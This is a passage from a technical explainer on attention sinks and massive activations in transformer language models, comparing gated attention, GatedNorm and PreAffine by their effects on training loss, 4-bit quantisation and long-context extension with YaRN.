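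A massive activation in the first token causes less quantization error if every token has its own scale, because the other tokens can then use finer levels. But Qiu and colleagues also found what they call residual sinks, a few entries of the hidden state that are unusually large in nearly every token. These persist in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, so removing the attention sink does not remove them.

Qiu and colleagues argue that both kinds of outlier work as a volume control. As in the first token's hidden state, one huge entry shrinks all the others during RMSNorm. The model then suppresses the huge entry itself with a very small scaling factor, such as 0.004 where most factors are close to 1. If the outlier makes up a share *r* of the vector's length before normalisation, the size afterwards is at most

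$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest scaling factor, and ε is the outlier's factor divided by it. With ε = 0.005, raising *r* from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the limit from 0.80 to 0.14 times $\lambda_{\max}$. The model can therefore shrink the whole vector by enlarging one entry. An attention sink similarly reduces a head's output.

They tested this idea, "outlier-driven rescaling", in models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens.

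| Change | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Cut off activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, cut off activations at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

PreAffine multiplies each entry by a learned factor just before RMSNorm, so the large values arise inside the normalisation step instead of in the residual stream. GatedNorm adds a small gate after each normalisation step, so the model can scale a vector down without using an outlier.

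Training failed without a gate when activations were clipped at 100, but succeeded with gated attention even when the limit was 10. This suggests that a model doesn't need large activations if it has another way to control the size of its updates.

Evidence about removing the normalisation is mixed. When Qiu and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, the best loss was 2.216, much worse than the ordinary model's 1.964. Sun and colleagues found no such increase in loss in their 7-billion-parameter models. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues could train the DynamicTanh model only at a rate of 0.0005, compared with 0.0043 for the ordinary model, whereas Sun and colleagues' ordinary models also did best at low rates.

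For the quantisation test, Qiu and colleagues trained larger models of about 24 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They stored both weights and activations in a 4-bit format. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks, with and without SmoothQuant, a method that shifts some of the range from activations to weights.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
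| Gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

The model with GatedNorm lost the least accuracy, and its 4-bit version scored higher than the 16-bit model with gated attention alone. PreAffine lost the most, presumably because it moves the large values without removing them. More than a third of GatedNorm's advantage at 16 bits comes from one mathematics test, so the average may overstate the general gain.

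All three models already had gated attention, so the test measures the benefit of removing residual sinks, not the first-token sink. Gates reduced extreme values in the other experiments, which should help quantisation, but measuring that benefit directly would require including an ordinary model, without gated attention, in the same comparison.

### Longer texts

The clearest benefit outside training conditions appears when developers use YaRN to extend a model to longer texts. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* first trained its models on texts of 32,000 tokens and then used YaRN to extend them to 128,000. Besides their higher RULER scores at the new lengths, the gated models kept more of their accuracy on texts no longer than those in training:

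| Text length (tokens) | Ordinary, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 90.6 | 88.1 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 87.1 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 84.6 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 37.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

After the rotary angles were altered, the ordinary model lost 42 points on 32,000-token texts and the gated model lost 7. The altered angles are the likely cause. Text length cannot explain the loss, because both models handled texts this long equally well before the change.

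Researchers could find out how much of this loss comes from the sink by testing the version whose gate never falls below 0.5, since it has a gate but keeps the sink. If it lost as much accuracy as the ordinary model, the sink would probably be the cause.

### Missing tokens, repetition and order

The designs differ most in what happens when the start of the input is missing. A sink token creates a new point of failure, because a model trained with one predicts very poorly without it. A learned score or a gate is part of the model's weights, so software cannot leave it out of the input or delete it from the cache. This should make such models more robust, but they could still depend on a start token for other reasons. Testing them with and without that token would show whether they do.

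For repetition, the formulas lead to different predictions. Suppose that each of *n* copies of a token has a score of *s*. With an extra term *E* in the denominator, the total weight on the copies is

$$\frac{n\,e^s}{E+n\,e^s}$$

If *E* is 1 and *s* is 0, a single token gets a weight of 0.5 and 1,000 copies get a total of 0.999. The head's output is therefore about twice as large for the long repetition, and later layers can use this difference to distinguish it from a single token. With ordinary softmax, the two outputs are the same, which is why the copies resemble a first token.

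A gate does not remove that resemblance, because the attention weights still sum to 1 and the gate depends only on the current token's hidden state, which is the same in both cases. A gated model may avoid the false sinks that Yona and colleagues found, because its massive activations are much smaller. But its last copy should still approach the state of a single token, and the model could still stop following the instructions. Both predictions are deduced from the formulas, not from experiments.

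The effect of gating on order effects is harder to predict. Attention to an empty first token limits how much early text influences later text, and a nearly closed gate does the same. If a model's gates limit this influence less than sink heads would have, early text could affect later text more. Standard benchmarks and perplexity, the main measures in both studies from the Qwen team, do not isolate this effect. Researchers could test for it by showing identically trained gated and ordinary models pairs of answers in both orders and measuring how often each model's choice changes.

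### Useful mechanism or workaround

Some researchers think the sink is useful to the model. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations work together to prevent excessive mixing between tokens. The failed training runs with limited activations also suggest that an ordinary model needs extreme values. On this view, removing the sink without replacing it is risky.

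Others regard first-token attention as a workaround for softmax. Miller took this view early, describing the softmax formula as a bug, and Li and colleagues call the sink "a controllable architectural property". The results with gates fit this view, since the model stops using the first token once a gate can turn a head off directly.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Being able to limit a head's output appears to be useful, but a model doesn't need the first token to do it. Qiu and colleagues trained a linear-attention model with no softmax that reached a loss of 1.933, lower than the ordinary model's 1.964. That model has its own gates, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without a way to limit a head's output.

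There is also little sign that the sink harms ordinary predictions. Perplexity in the gated models was almost the same despite large differences in first-token attention. The sink's known problems arise mainly when someone alters the rotary angles, deletes tokens or lowers the precision. Operators of an existing model therefore have good reason to preserve its sink, while developers of a new model can use a gate instead.
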